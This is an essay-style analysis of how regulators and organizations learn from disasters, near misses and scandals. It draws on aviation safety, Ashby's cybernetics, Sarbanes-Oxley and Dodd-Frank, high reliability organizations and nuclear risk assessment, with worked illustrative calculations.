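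Downer reads the January 2024 accident on an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 very differently. A panel that filled an unused door opening blew out as the plane climbed away from Portland. Nobody died, partly because the nearest seats were empty. When Downer wrote about it soon afterward, early reports indicated that someone had left out the bolts, which the NTSB later confirmed. Engineers learned nothing new about aircraft from the accident, since securing bolts is about the easiest part of building a reliable one. Downer takes the failure as a sign that Boeing's culture had deteriorated, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

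He worries that aviation's method depends on judgments that no regulator can fully write into rules. The FAA can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but it cannot precisely define the boundary between them. The MAX was a modification of a 1960s design. A manufacturer that stops making the expensive, cautious choice in such cases will usually avoid accidents for years, because each choice concerns a very small risk. The accident record can therefore look good long after the habits that produced it have gone.

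### Whether foresight deserves more credit

Downer may give engineers too little credit in his history. In *Safety III*, Nancy Leveson (2020), an engineer at MIT, objects to a similar picture drawn by the safety theorist Erik Hollnagel, who described conventional safety work as largely reactive. She writes that in 40 years in safety engineering she has not seen this approach, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organizations. Engineers in her field list a machine's hazards before anyone builds it and try to design them out. She was not writing about Downer, but her objection applies to him too. A history based on accidents leaves out the dangers that engineers foresaw and removed, so it will make it look as though people learned mostly from accidents.

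Foresight and learning from experience are also hard to separate. A chapter on airliners in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how engineering practice changed to make flying safer, and begins its history of the jets with the Comet and its accidents. Britain's later fatigue test for new cabins was a form of foresight learned from those accidents. Downer calls rigorous analysis vital and argues only that it stops being useful well short of a billion hours. On that reading, engineers get the first several nines of reliability from foresight and the rest from experience.

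A harder problem for Downer is that new aircraft types have often performed well from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, and no passenger died in a crash of one until 2013. If reliability came only from slowly learning about each machine, the 777's early years should have been more like the Comet's. Downer replies that new airliners differ little from earlier ones. *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)* (Spinardi and Slayton, 2015) independently supports him, describing long-range airliners as having changed only incrementally in fifty years from one basic design, a mostly aluminum tube with swept wings.

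The same two researchers later found, however, that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies in a footnote that this shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. That reply is a little too convenient, because if a successful aircraft is treated as barely new and an unsuccessful one as a departure, no record could be evidence against his argument.

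The Boeing 787 is a fairer test because the FAA identified one of its novelties in advance. Large airliners had not used lithium-ion batteries in the way the 787 did, so the FAA wrote special conditions for them. Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours. By early 2013 this had happened twice in a fleet that had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, which is at least 200 times the calculated rate, and the FAA grounded the 787 for about three months. Downer would expect such an error. The aircraft's largely composite body has done much better, which fits his account only if military experience with composites carried over to a large airliner.

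### Control that works through error

W. Ross Ashby had worked out a general version of the problem long before in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on control in machines and living things. Ashby defined a regulator as anything that keeps an important quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Some regulators can respond to the disturbance itself, as a mouse does when it sees a cat and reaches its hole before the cat strikes. Anticipatory control in general works this way.

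When someone lowers a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. Ashby calls this regulation by error. The human body does something similar at high altitude, where it makes more red blood cells only after its tissues have gone short of oxygen. Scandal-driven reform is also regulation by error, since legislators learn about the danger from the harm it does.

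Ashby shows that a regulator can never be perfect if all its information about disturbances comes through the quantity it is supposed to hold steady. If it held that quantity completely steady, it would get no information and have nothing to act on. The better it regulates, the less information it gets. Airlines are now in a similar position, with few fatal accidents a year to learn from.

Imperfect control is often good enough. Ashby's condition for this is that harm comes in degrees, so that small errors provide the information that prevents large ones. An animal, for example, passes through many degrees of thirst before it dies, so it has time to find water.

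A regulator also needs suitable responses. Ashby imagines a table with a row for each possible disturbance, a column for each possible response, and an outcome in each cell. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then *r* disturbances and *c* responses must produce at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. With nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below three. Measured in logarithms, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ashby calls this the law of requisite variety. He gives the example of a press photographer. If twenty subjects all need different settings for exposure and distance, the camera must have at least twenty settings.

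On this view, each reform adds a response to a disturbance that has already occurred. The rule about testing complete cabins addresses metal fatigue but not software that relies on a single faulty sensor. A regulator that has dealt with many different failures will have many responses, which fits Haunschild and Sullivan's finding that airlines learned more from varied failures than from similar ones. But it may have no response to a new kind of disturbance.

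One response can sometimes handle several disturbances, so the stock of responses does not have to grow one item at a time. Ashby extends the law to cover this. If each outcome appears *k* times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log *k*. Training junior crew to speak up, for example, helps with both low fuel and an occupied runway. Grounding a fleet works against almost any mechanical fault, even an undiagnosed one. Wildavsky's resilience consists largely of having responses like these.

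### Learning that has to survive its own trials

Ashby's earlier book, *Design for a Brain* (1952), explains where new responses come from by describing what he called an ultrastable system. *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization*, which applies the idea to organizations, explains that such a system has two feedback loops. One makes ordinary corrections, as a pilot does in a gust of wind. The other operates when those corrections are failing and some quantity essential to survival, such as body temperature, is approaching its limit. It keeps changing how the system reacts until something works. A regulator rewriting the rules after a crash does much the same. Ashby disliked the phrase "trial and error" for this and preferred "hunt and stick," because the attempts go on and on and the important part is the success at the end.

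W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat out of four connected units with magnets. Whenever the magnets strayed too far from the center, the machine switched to new connections chosen at random, and it kept switching every few seconds until the magnets settled. In one run, three arrangements failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby called the method "essentially useless" where the environment contains sudden "lethal" jumps. He gave the example of a homeostat in which one position released a powerful spring that dragged the magnets away. The machine would go straight into that position, because nothing on the way there would have triggered a correction. People who set traps or poison vermin exploit the same weakness in animals, which is why the first dose of poison has to kill.

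The system also has no defense against harm it cannot sense. Ashby's example is a seven-year-old girl who felt no pain. When she was a year old, her parents noticed her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a recent fracture she had never complained about. Several times her mother smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

Even when no single change is fatal and no harm is hidden, the system has to try each arrangement for the right length of time. It may abandon one that would have succeeded if it moves on too quickly, or let the damage become serious if it keeps a bad one too long, as Boeing and the FAA did when they kept the MAX flying.

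The number of trials needed can also be a problem. Suppose that any random arrangement has a one in ten chance of suiting a given environment, and that a system needs about a second to find one that does. Ashby calculated that the system would need about a minute and a half to find an arrangement that suited three environments at once, and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suited twenty. He proposed dividing the system into parts that adapt separately, so that a change to one does not undo what the others have achieved. Airliner manufacturers do roughly this when they alter a few things in each new model and leave the rest alone, which lets them keep old solutions while they look for new ones.

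### How quickly correction has to come

Ashby's warning about persisting too long with a bad trial can be turned into a rough deadline. The calculation that follows is only an illustration, and neither he nor Downer makes it. Suppose that some harm doubles every *T* months. Suppose also that ruin, the point after which nobody is able to correct anything, lies at *R* times the size at which people first notice the harm. After *t* months the harm is 2^(*t*/*T*) times its first noticed size. It reaches ruin when 2^(*t*/*T*) = *R*, which gives the condition:

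correction time < *T* × log₂(*R*)

Correction here includes diagnosis, rule-making and enforcement. If *R* is 1,000, log₂(*R*) is about ten, so people have about ten doublings to act. That is about ten years if the harm doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month.

Congress and the president enacted the 1938 drug law about eight months after the first reports of deaths from the elixir, and the 1958 Federal Aviation Act almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. If a harm doubled every month and *R* were 1,000, the drug law would have left less than two months to put it into effect, and the aviation law would have come more than a year too late.

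If people detect the harm at half the size, *R* doubles, but they gain only one more doubling time, whereas halving the rate of growth doubles the whole deadline. The worst case is *R* = 1, where the harm is already ruinous when people first notice it. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so no correction is fast enough. This is another form of the problem with Ashby's powerful spring. The longer a harm grows unnoticed, the closer *R* gets to 1.

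The assumption of steady doubling fits harms that spread by copying themselves, such as an infectious disease or a computer worm, but not plane crashes. One crash does not cause another, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type within days. The slow response to the first MAX crash led to more deaths, but it never threatened the institutions that had to learn from the crash.

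## The case against laws written after scandals: fighting the last war

Acting quickly has its own drawbacks. The telephone company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on July 21, 2002, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nine days later. A response that fast would come in time for almost any growing harm, but critics of the Act think Congress moved so fast because it had stopped asking whether its remedies would work. They also complain more broadly that legislators who write laws after a scandal are fighting the last war, because they aim at the failure they have just seen rather than the failures most likely to come next.

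### From Enron to Sarbanes-Oxley

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits. It had kept debts off its books through partnerships run by its finance chief, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, but the Senate took up legislation only in July, after WorldCom admitted to booking billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. By then the S&P 500 index of large American companies had lost more than a third of its value in a year, and elections were four months away. The index reached its low for July on the 23rd, the day before negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final bill.

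Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect and discipline auditors, who had largely policed themselves. Congress also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The audit committee, the group of directors who deal with the auditor, now had to consist entirely of people with no other financial tie to the company. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify the accounts and faced prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Under section 404, managers had to assess their company's internal controls, meaning its safeguards against error and theft, and the auditor had to vouch for that assessment. Congress banned most company loans to executives because some at Enron, WorldCom and elsewhere had borrowed enormous sums.

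Some of this responded directly to Enron, but much of it was older. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the stock market's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had tried in 2000 to ban consulting by auditors and settled for partial limits. The stock exchanges had required independent audit committees since 1999. The loan ban was new, but senators added it on the floor without debate, replacing a clause that would only have required companies to disclose such loans.

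### What the research had found

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, compared four of these provisions with the academic studies relevant to them. Of 16 studies of independent audit committees, ten found no benefit from making the committee completely independent, one gave inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, though three of those five had serious flaws in their methods. Of 25 studies of auditors who also did consulting, 19 did not support the ban, and three of those 19 found that audits were better when the auditor did other work. The only study of executive loans found that they modestly increased managers' share ownership, which was the usual purpose of the loans. The two studies of certification, which both examined an earlier SEC order, disagreed.

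Romano acknowledges that much of this research appeared too late for Congress to use, but she thinks enough existed to make legislators hesitate. Only five of the 63 witnesses at the main hearings referred to any data on whether consulting harmed audits. One of them, who favored restrictions, said his view did not rest on empirical evidence.

She makes a good case that Congress didn't look at the evidence, but it is less clear that the evidence was against the provisions. Many of the studies measured modest distortions in the accounts of ordinary companies, and a rule that prevented one Enron among thousands could be worth having even if its benefit didn't show up in such data. She also sets aside the new board for auditors, which was the largest change and the one that most directly addressed what had gone wrong. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the Act was unevenly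 drafted but thought it had improved how companies were run. He added that nobody yet had definitive data on whether some provisions were worth their cost.

The cost fell hardest on small companies. In one survey that Romano cites, companies with revenues above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help with the internal-control rules, and those with revenues below $25 million expected to spend $222,200. As a share of those revenue thresholds, the small companies' expected spending was about 15 times as high, but only ten of them answered the survey.

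Romano's second case is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the 2008 financial crisis. It ran to 848 pages, against 66 for Sarbanes-Oxley, and ordered regulators to write some 400 rules. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she argues that financial markets change so fast that regulators will usually address problems that have already passed. In her view, Dodd-Frank failed to address even the last crisis, because it left alone Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies she puts at its center.

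Her other example is the Basel accords, the international agreements on how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. Expert regulators negotiated them, often over many years and with little press attention. Yet the accords treated home mortgages as especially safe, which encouraged banks around the world to buy large amounts of the same assets before 2008. This supports her point about uncertainty but weakens the case against crisis laws in particular, because haste cannot be the main problem if calm experts with plenty of time also write bad rules.

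Romano accepts that politicians will always act in a crisis, so she wants the laws they pass to expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them. A panel of independent experts would review each law against criteria written into it, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. Congress would then have to vote on the panel's recommendation by a fixed date. She also wants regulators to have more freedom to grant exemptions and test different rules on a small scale.

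### Coffee's reply

John Coffee thinks this remedy would make the real problem worse. Investors are numerous, scattered and poorly organized, while banks and large companies are few and well funded. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, he draws on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that small, cohesive groups usually beat large, loose ones in contests over legislation. A crisis briefly reverses this because public anger gives politicians a reason to organize the larger group, so Coffee expects reformers to lose if they wait for calmer times.

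Reforms passed after scandals are often weakened once public attention fades. Officials write the detailed rules timidly and enforce them weakly, and eventually Congress trims the law itself. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces this pattern, known as the regulatory sine curve, back to the South Sea Bubble, the British stock market crash of 1720. He admits that hurried laws can go too far, as with the cost of section 404 for smaller companies. But he thinks such flaws usually get fixed, so the greater danger is that too little reform will survive. On this view, an expiry date would give the industry a scheduled opportunity to end the law after the public had stopped paying attention.

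Romano answers that investors are not so helpless, since trade unions, public pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in good times and bad. She also finds Coffee inconsistent, because if industry dominates the regulators, he can hardly trust them to remove only the bad parts of a law. But his two claims are more compatible than she allows. An industry that opposes every costly rule will get rid of some bad rules along with the good ones, and the bad ones may well go first because they have fewer defenders.

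The two positions also imply different histories of regulation. Romano's *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a one-way ratchet, but if Coffee is right, regulation should rise and then fall.

### The curve since 2002

Sarbanes-Oxley looks more like a ratchet. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, found the Act and the board it created almost intact after a decade of fierce criticism, except for section 404. The board relaxed that section's requirements in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently excused companies worth less than $75 million from having an auditor vouch for their controls. In 2012 Congress gave most newly listed companies up to five years' grace. According to Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, the SEC exempted more small and midsize companies in 2020. But Congress also expanded the board's powers in 2010 to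 cover the auditors of stockbrokers, after the financier Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light.

In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. Coates, a law professor and former SEC official, told a House subcommittee that June that nothing suggested it was time to end the board's work. The board was still operating in 2026, though the SEC had replaced its chair.

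Dodd-Frank has followed Coffee's curve much more closely. By June 2013, regulators had missed 175 of the 279 deadlines that had passed, according to Wilmarth's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2013). Congress had also told them to restrain bonuses that rewarded bankers for taking excessive risks. They published draft rules in 2011 and 2016 but, Coffee reports, adopted neither. Some of the agencies tried again in 2024 without the Federal Reserve, but did not adopt a rule then either.

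The clearest downturn in regulation came in 2018, when Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the threshold for Dodd-Frank's closer supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. About two dozen banks escaped the stricter rules, though the Federal Reserve could still apply some of them to banks above $100 billion. Coffee agreed that $50 billion had been too low, but he pointed out that Countrywide, the reckless mortgage lender at the heart of the 2008 crisis, had been in the range Congress was now exempting. He added that stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical crisis, might have exposed it early.

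Five years later Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets. Signature Bank and First Republic failed within the next two months, and both also had assets between the old and new thresholds. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed managers first, but it also found that the 2018 law and a gentler style of supervision had made oversight less effective. The law mattered most for Silicon Valley Bank, since the other two had no parent company for the Federal Reserve to supervise.

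Coffee's warning therefore held up well, but so did Romano's. Silicon Valley Bank had put its depositors' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which regulators after 2008 regarded as among the safest things a bank could own. The bonds lost much of their market value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The bank was weakly supervised, but the stricter supervision it had escaped was designed for a different crisis. The Federal Reserve's main stress test for large banks in 2022 assumed a deep recession with interest rates near zero, as in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank might well have passed it.

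The reform that should have followed barely got started. In July 2023 regulators proposed that large banks hold substantially more capital. The banks ran a national advertising campaign against the plan, and regulators promised to cut the increase roughly in half but never adopted it. In 2025 they loosened a limit on borrowing by the largest banks, due to take full effect by April 2026. Congress also cut the maximum budget of the consumer bureau that Dodd-Frank had created by almost half. So in 2026 regulation was still loosening, three years after failures that might have reversed the trend.

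It is hard to generalize from two American laws. Coffee himself notes that Europe was slower to reform after 2008 and has undone much less, perhaps because no single party can control the European Union as one can control Congress. Romano (2024) tested part of her own theory on a century of American legislation. She reported that financial crises do bring new laws, and that the regulatory impact of these laws differs significantly from that of laws passed in normal times. Trebbi (2024) objected that she had counted only three crises between 1915 and 2016, all in banking, although a standard database lists twelve. He also doubted that the text of a law is a good measure of its strictness.

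### Whether Sarbanes-Oxley worked

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Act. Companies' financial reports seemed to have become more reliable, and the cost of complying had fallen over time, but the evidence that the Act had caused the improvement was weak. Research on whether it had done more good than harm was inconclusive. They think the argument continues because researchers can measure audit fees but not any frauds the Act prevented, so they mostly keep their original opinions.

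Coates was more confident in 2025. He told Congress that companies corrected their past accounts more often just after the Act, as audits improved, and then less often. He also said that the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell shares, which widens when traders are nervous, grew before the Act and shrank afterward. This rise and fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because of regression to the mean. An unusually bad year is usually bad partly by chance, so the next year tends to be closer to normal with or without a new law.

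Suppose that investigators uncover an average of ten large frauds a year, that the number varies purely at random (a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events), and that Congress passes a reform only after a year with 15 or more. About one year in twelve will reach that threshold, and those years will average a little over 16 frauds. If the reform is useless, the next year will still average ten, a drop of 38 percent, and about 95 times in 100 it will have fewer frauds than the year that prompted the law. If the reform prevents a fifth of all frauds, the next year will average eight, and someone comparing only the two years would conclude that the law cut fraud in half.

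Bad years may also cluster, as they do when a stock market boom encourages fraud. If the average is 10 frauds a year and half of any departure from it carries over into the next year, a year with 16 frauds will be followed by one with about 13. That drop is smaller than it would be if the years were independent, but it still makes a useless reform look moderately successful.

Researchers can separate a law's effect from regression to the mean by comparing companies the law covers with similar companies it doesn't, since both groups will have had the same bad luck. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to nearly every listed company at once, which left few good comparisons apart from the small companies excused from part of section 404. Regression to the mean may also contribute to Coffee's curve. A quieter year will usually follow a reform whether or not the rules did anything, and it makes the rules look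 unnecessary.

### Why reformers look backward

Reformers have reasons besides carelessness to aim at the last failure. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a recent disaster comes to mind easily. Legislators also have to be seen to act, and, as Romano points out, doing something is easier to explain to anxious voters than waiting for a careful diagnosis. The policy window also favors proposals that have already been written. Romano thinks the most opportunistic example after Enron was a campaign finance law that had been stalled in Congress and was unrelated to the company's failure.

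Investigators contribute to the problem when they stop at the proximate cause, the last thing to go wrong before the harm. It is usually the easiest to prove and the cheapest to fix. After Enron, the proximate cause was executives who lied about profits. Romano notes in a footnote that, during the debates, some members of Congress blamed an earlier reform for encouraging executives to inflate profits. To curb executive pay, Congress had limited the tax deduction for salaries above $1 million unless the pay depended on performance. Companies then paid their managers more in shares and stock options, which gave them a strong reason to keep the share price up. The booming market of the 1990s would have made options popular anyway, so the tax rule was at most part of the cause. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives could lose their bonuses if the company had to correct its accounts, and early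 research suggested that companies responded by raising fixed salaries.

### Shoes, cockpit doors and lifeboats

Some rules stay in force after they stop being useful. In December 2001 a passenger named Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami. From 2006 the US Transportation Security Administration made nearly all passengers take off their shoes at checkpoints, and it did not drop the rule until July 2025. For more than a decade before that, it had let travelers in its fast lanes keep their shoes on. Officials had little reason to drop the rule sooner, because it took each passenger only a minute or so and whoever dropped it would have been blamed for the next shoe bomb.

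A fix can also create a new way to fail. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that the crew could lock against anyone in the cabin. On March 24, 2015, the copilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out when he left the cockpit, then flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people. The danger was already known from a crash in Namibia in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his copilot and crashed the plane, killing 33. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators advised airlines to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, but they relaxed the advice the following year, and German airlines abandoned the practice in 2017. The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they contributed to, but nobody can count the hijackings they deterred.

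The *Titanic* sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people on board, and in March 1915 Congress passed a law requiring more of them. That July the owners of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, added several boats and rafts to its upper decks. Three weeks later the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago with about 2,500 people aboard, and 844 of them died. The transport historian George Hilton blamed the extra weight. The *Eastland* had been dangerously unstable for years and had nearly capsized at least once before, so the added weight probably capsized a ship that was already unsafe. Congress had written the law with slow sinkings in the open sea in mind, and lifeboats were little use on a ship that rolled over within minutes.

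Reforms also draw people and money away from other dangers. After September 11 the FBI moved more than 1,800 agents, nearly a third of those in its criminal programs, to terrorism and intelligence work. In 2004 a senior FBI official publicly warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud, but the bureau had few agents left to pursue it in the years before the 2008 crisis. This kind of harm is the hardest to trace to a reform, because the neglected danger may have nothing to do with the original scandal.

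### When the last war comes back

The best defense of backward-looking rules is that old failures often return. Diethylene glycol killed children in Haiti almost sixty years after it killed the elixir's victims. Silicon Valley Bank made the same mistake as the American savings and loan associations, which issued decades-long loans at low fixed rates and were ruined when interest rates soared around 1980. Regulators in 2022 would have done better if they had also guarded against a repeat of that failure.

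The loan ban in Sarbanes-Oxley, which Romano called a self-evident policy error, also looks better after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its sister company had lent the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, $1 billion. FTX was privately owned, so the ban did not apply to it. John Ray, who took charge after the collapse and had earlier wound up Enron, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. The single study of executive loans measured their usual effects, but the ban is meant for the rare company whose boss is looting it, and an average will not reveal those cases.

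The return of old failures is also a problem for expiry dates. If a type of disaster happens once every 30 years on average, the chance of six years without one is e^(−6/30), or about 82 percent, even with no rule against it. A panel reviewing the rule after six quiet years would therefore learn a lot about its costs and almost nothing about what it prevented. The panel could look at longer records and at other countries, but it would still be judging a danger that few people remembered. Romano's procedure would probably have ended the shoe rule by about 2012. But a panel meeting that year, with interest rates near zero, would have had trouble justifying a rule about how rising rates affect banks.

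## Whether near misses, tests and risk models can replace disasters

A panel reviewing safety rules in a year without disasters would do better if it could learn from milder events. Many people who study safety think good institutions already do this, and that an organization can learn most of the lessons of a disaster, without the deaths, by taking its small errors and narrow escapes seriously. Ashby's account of regulation by error allows for this, since such regulation works when harm comes in degrees, and a near miss (an event that could have become an accident but did not) is the mildest degree.

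### Carriers and control towers

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organizations that did dangerous work for years with hardly any accidents. They studied American air traffic control and two US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews with high turnover launch and land jets on a crowded deck. On the carriers, rank mattered less as danger rose, and a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop flight operations without asking anyone.

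The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later listed five hallmarks of these "high reliability organizations," starting with a preoccupation with failure. Weick tells of a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the sailor for reporting a mistake that in many workplaces he would have kept to himself.

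The researchers picked these organizations for their good records, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that much of the safety came from engineering. Air traffic control works because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. The researchers visited the carriers in peacetime, when a carrier could delay a landing or send a plane elsewhere.

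### Perrow and Sagan

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices add complexity and may cause accidents themselves. If Perrow is right, people can learn only so much from near misses, because the next accident will come from a combination of failures nobody has seen.

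Leveson and colleagues think Perrow was right about complexity but careless in applying it. He classified whole industries, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. He also conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two schools in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. He found a long series of close calls behind a record that seemed to favor the optimists, since no American weapon had ever detonated by accident. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to sound as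 the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

Sagan was more troubled by what people did after near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their missiles so they could launch them without the usual outside check. When investigators came, someone altered the evidence to hide this from senior commanders. Elsewhere, officers described narrow escapes as proof that the safeguards had worked. Commanders had careers and budgets to protect, and secrecy helped them do so.

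Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses could show either how lucky the country had been or how well defended the system was. We can't tell which from the absence of an explosion. But Sagan's evidence on learning doesn't depend on the answer, because an organization that falsifies its records cannot learn from its close calls.

### Reporting what almost happened

On December 1, 1974, a controller cleared TWA Flight 514 for an approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had misread the same clearance about six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots after the crew reported the mistake, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

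The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone in aviation can send in a report. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may call the sender with questions. They then return the strip of the form with the sender's name and remove identifying details from the rest. They warn the FAA or a manufacturer about urgent hazards and put the anonymous reports into a public database. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days, though neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

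The program gives up punishment in exchange for information that no instrument records. John Downer, reviewing Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* on a London School of Economics blog, gives the example of an air traffic controller who almost confuses two flights' call signs. The controller may never notice the danger, and if he does, nobody else will know unless he tells them. Despite his doubts about other industries, Downer agrees that airlines need such information now that crashes are so rare.

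However, voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because a rise in reports may mean more danger or only more willingness to report. They are good at revealing that a kind of error exists, but people still have to work out how much it matters.

### Putting numbers on accidents that have not happened

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause it. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the first large study of this kind for nuclear power, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Analysts start with an event that disturbs the plant and trace what follows if each safeguard in turn works or fails, which produces a branching diagram called an event tree.

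Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses outside electricity once every 20 years on average, a chance of 0.05 a year. Its backup generators then fail one time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for some hours, but it fails one time in ten. If the pump works, engineers must restore power before its batteries run out, and they are too late one time in five.

| After outside power fails | Calculation | Chance per year | Core |
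|---|---|---|---|
| Generators work | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.00036 | Safe |
| Generators fail, pump works, power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.00009 | Damaged |
| Generators fail, pump fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00005 | Damaged |

The two paths to core damage have a combined frequency of 0.00014 a year, or about one damaged core in 7,100 years. The tree is most useful for comparing remedies, which an owner can do without any core being damaged. Halving the generators' failure rate halves the total, while halving the pump's failure rate cuts it by only 14 percent.

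The total is only as accurate as the branches and the numbers assigned to them. If one power failure in 50 comes from a storm that also floods the generators, the generators' chance of failing rises from 1 percent to about 3 percent, and the risk to the core roughly triples. An analyst who did not consider floods would miss this increase. Downer found the same weakness in tests.

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, uses such models to measure near misses. After an event at a plant, its analysts estimate how likely core damage was. They set the failure probability to 1 for whatever failed and keep the usual probability for everything that worked. In the invented plant, a night without outside power would score 0.01 × 0.28, or 0.0028, even if the generators started. If the generators failed and the pump prevented core damage, the score would be 0.28. If analysts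 instead treated equipment that worked as certain to work, every event without core damage would score zero.

The same method covers faults found before any event exposes them. Suppose inspectors discover that the generators have been broken for a tenth of a year, during which outside power never failed. The chance of core damage in that period was 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.28, or 0.0014, a hundred times the normal figure. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this estimate reaches one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it reaches one in 1,000. Regulators can therefore rank uneventful periods by how dangerous they were and check whether the model omits a way for an accident to happen.

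### Why people take a near miss as good news

Few people judge near misses in this way without a formal method. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission who had cut corners under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and differently after the failure.

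Dillon and Tinsley then tested how near misses affect choices by asking people whether to drive an imaginary Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it chose the riskier option more often.

Surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than people feared, which could justify the participants' choices. Dillon and Tinsley considered this and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. But these choices were hypothetical, and managers who could lose a real spacecraft may be more careful.

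The way a near miss is described can also affect how much risk people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur and became more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened.

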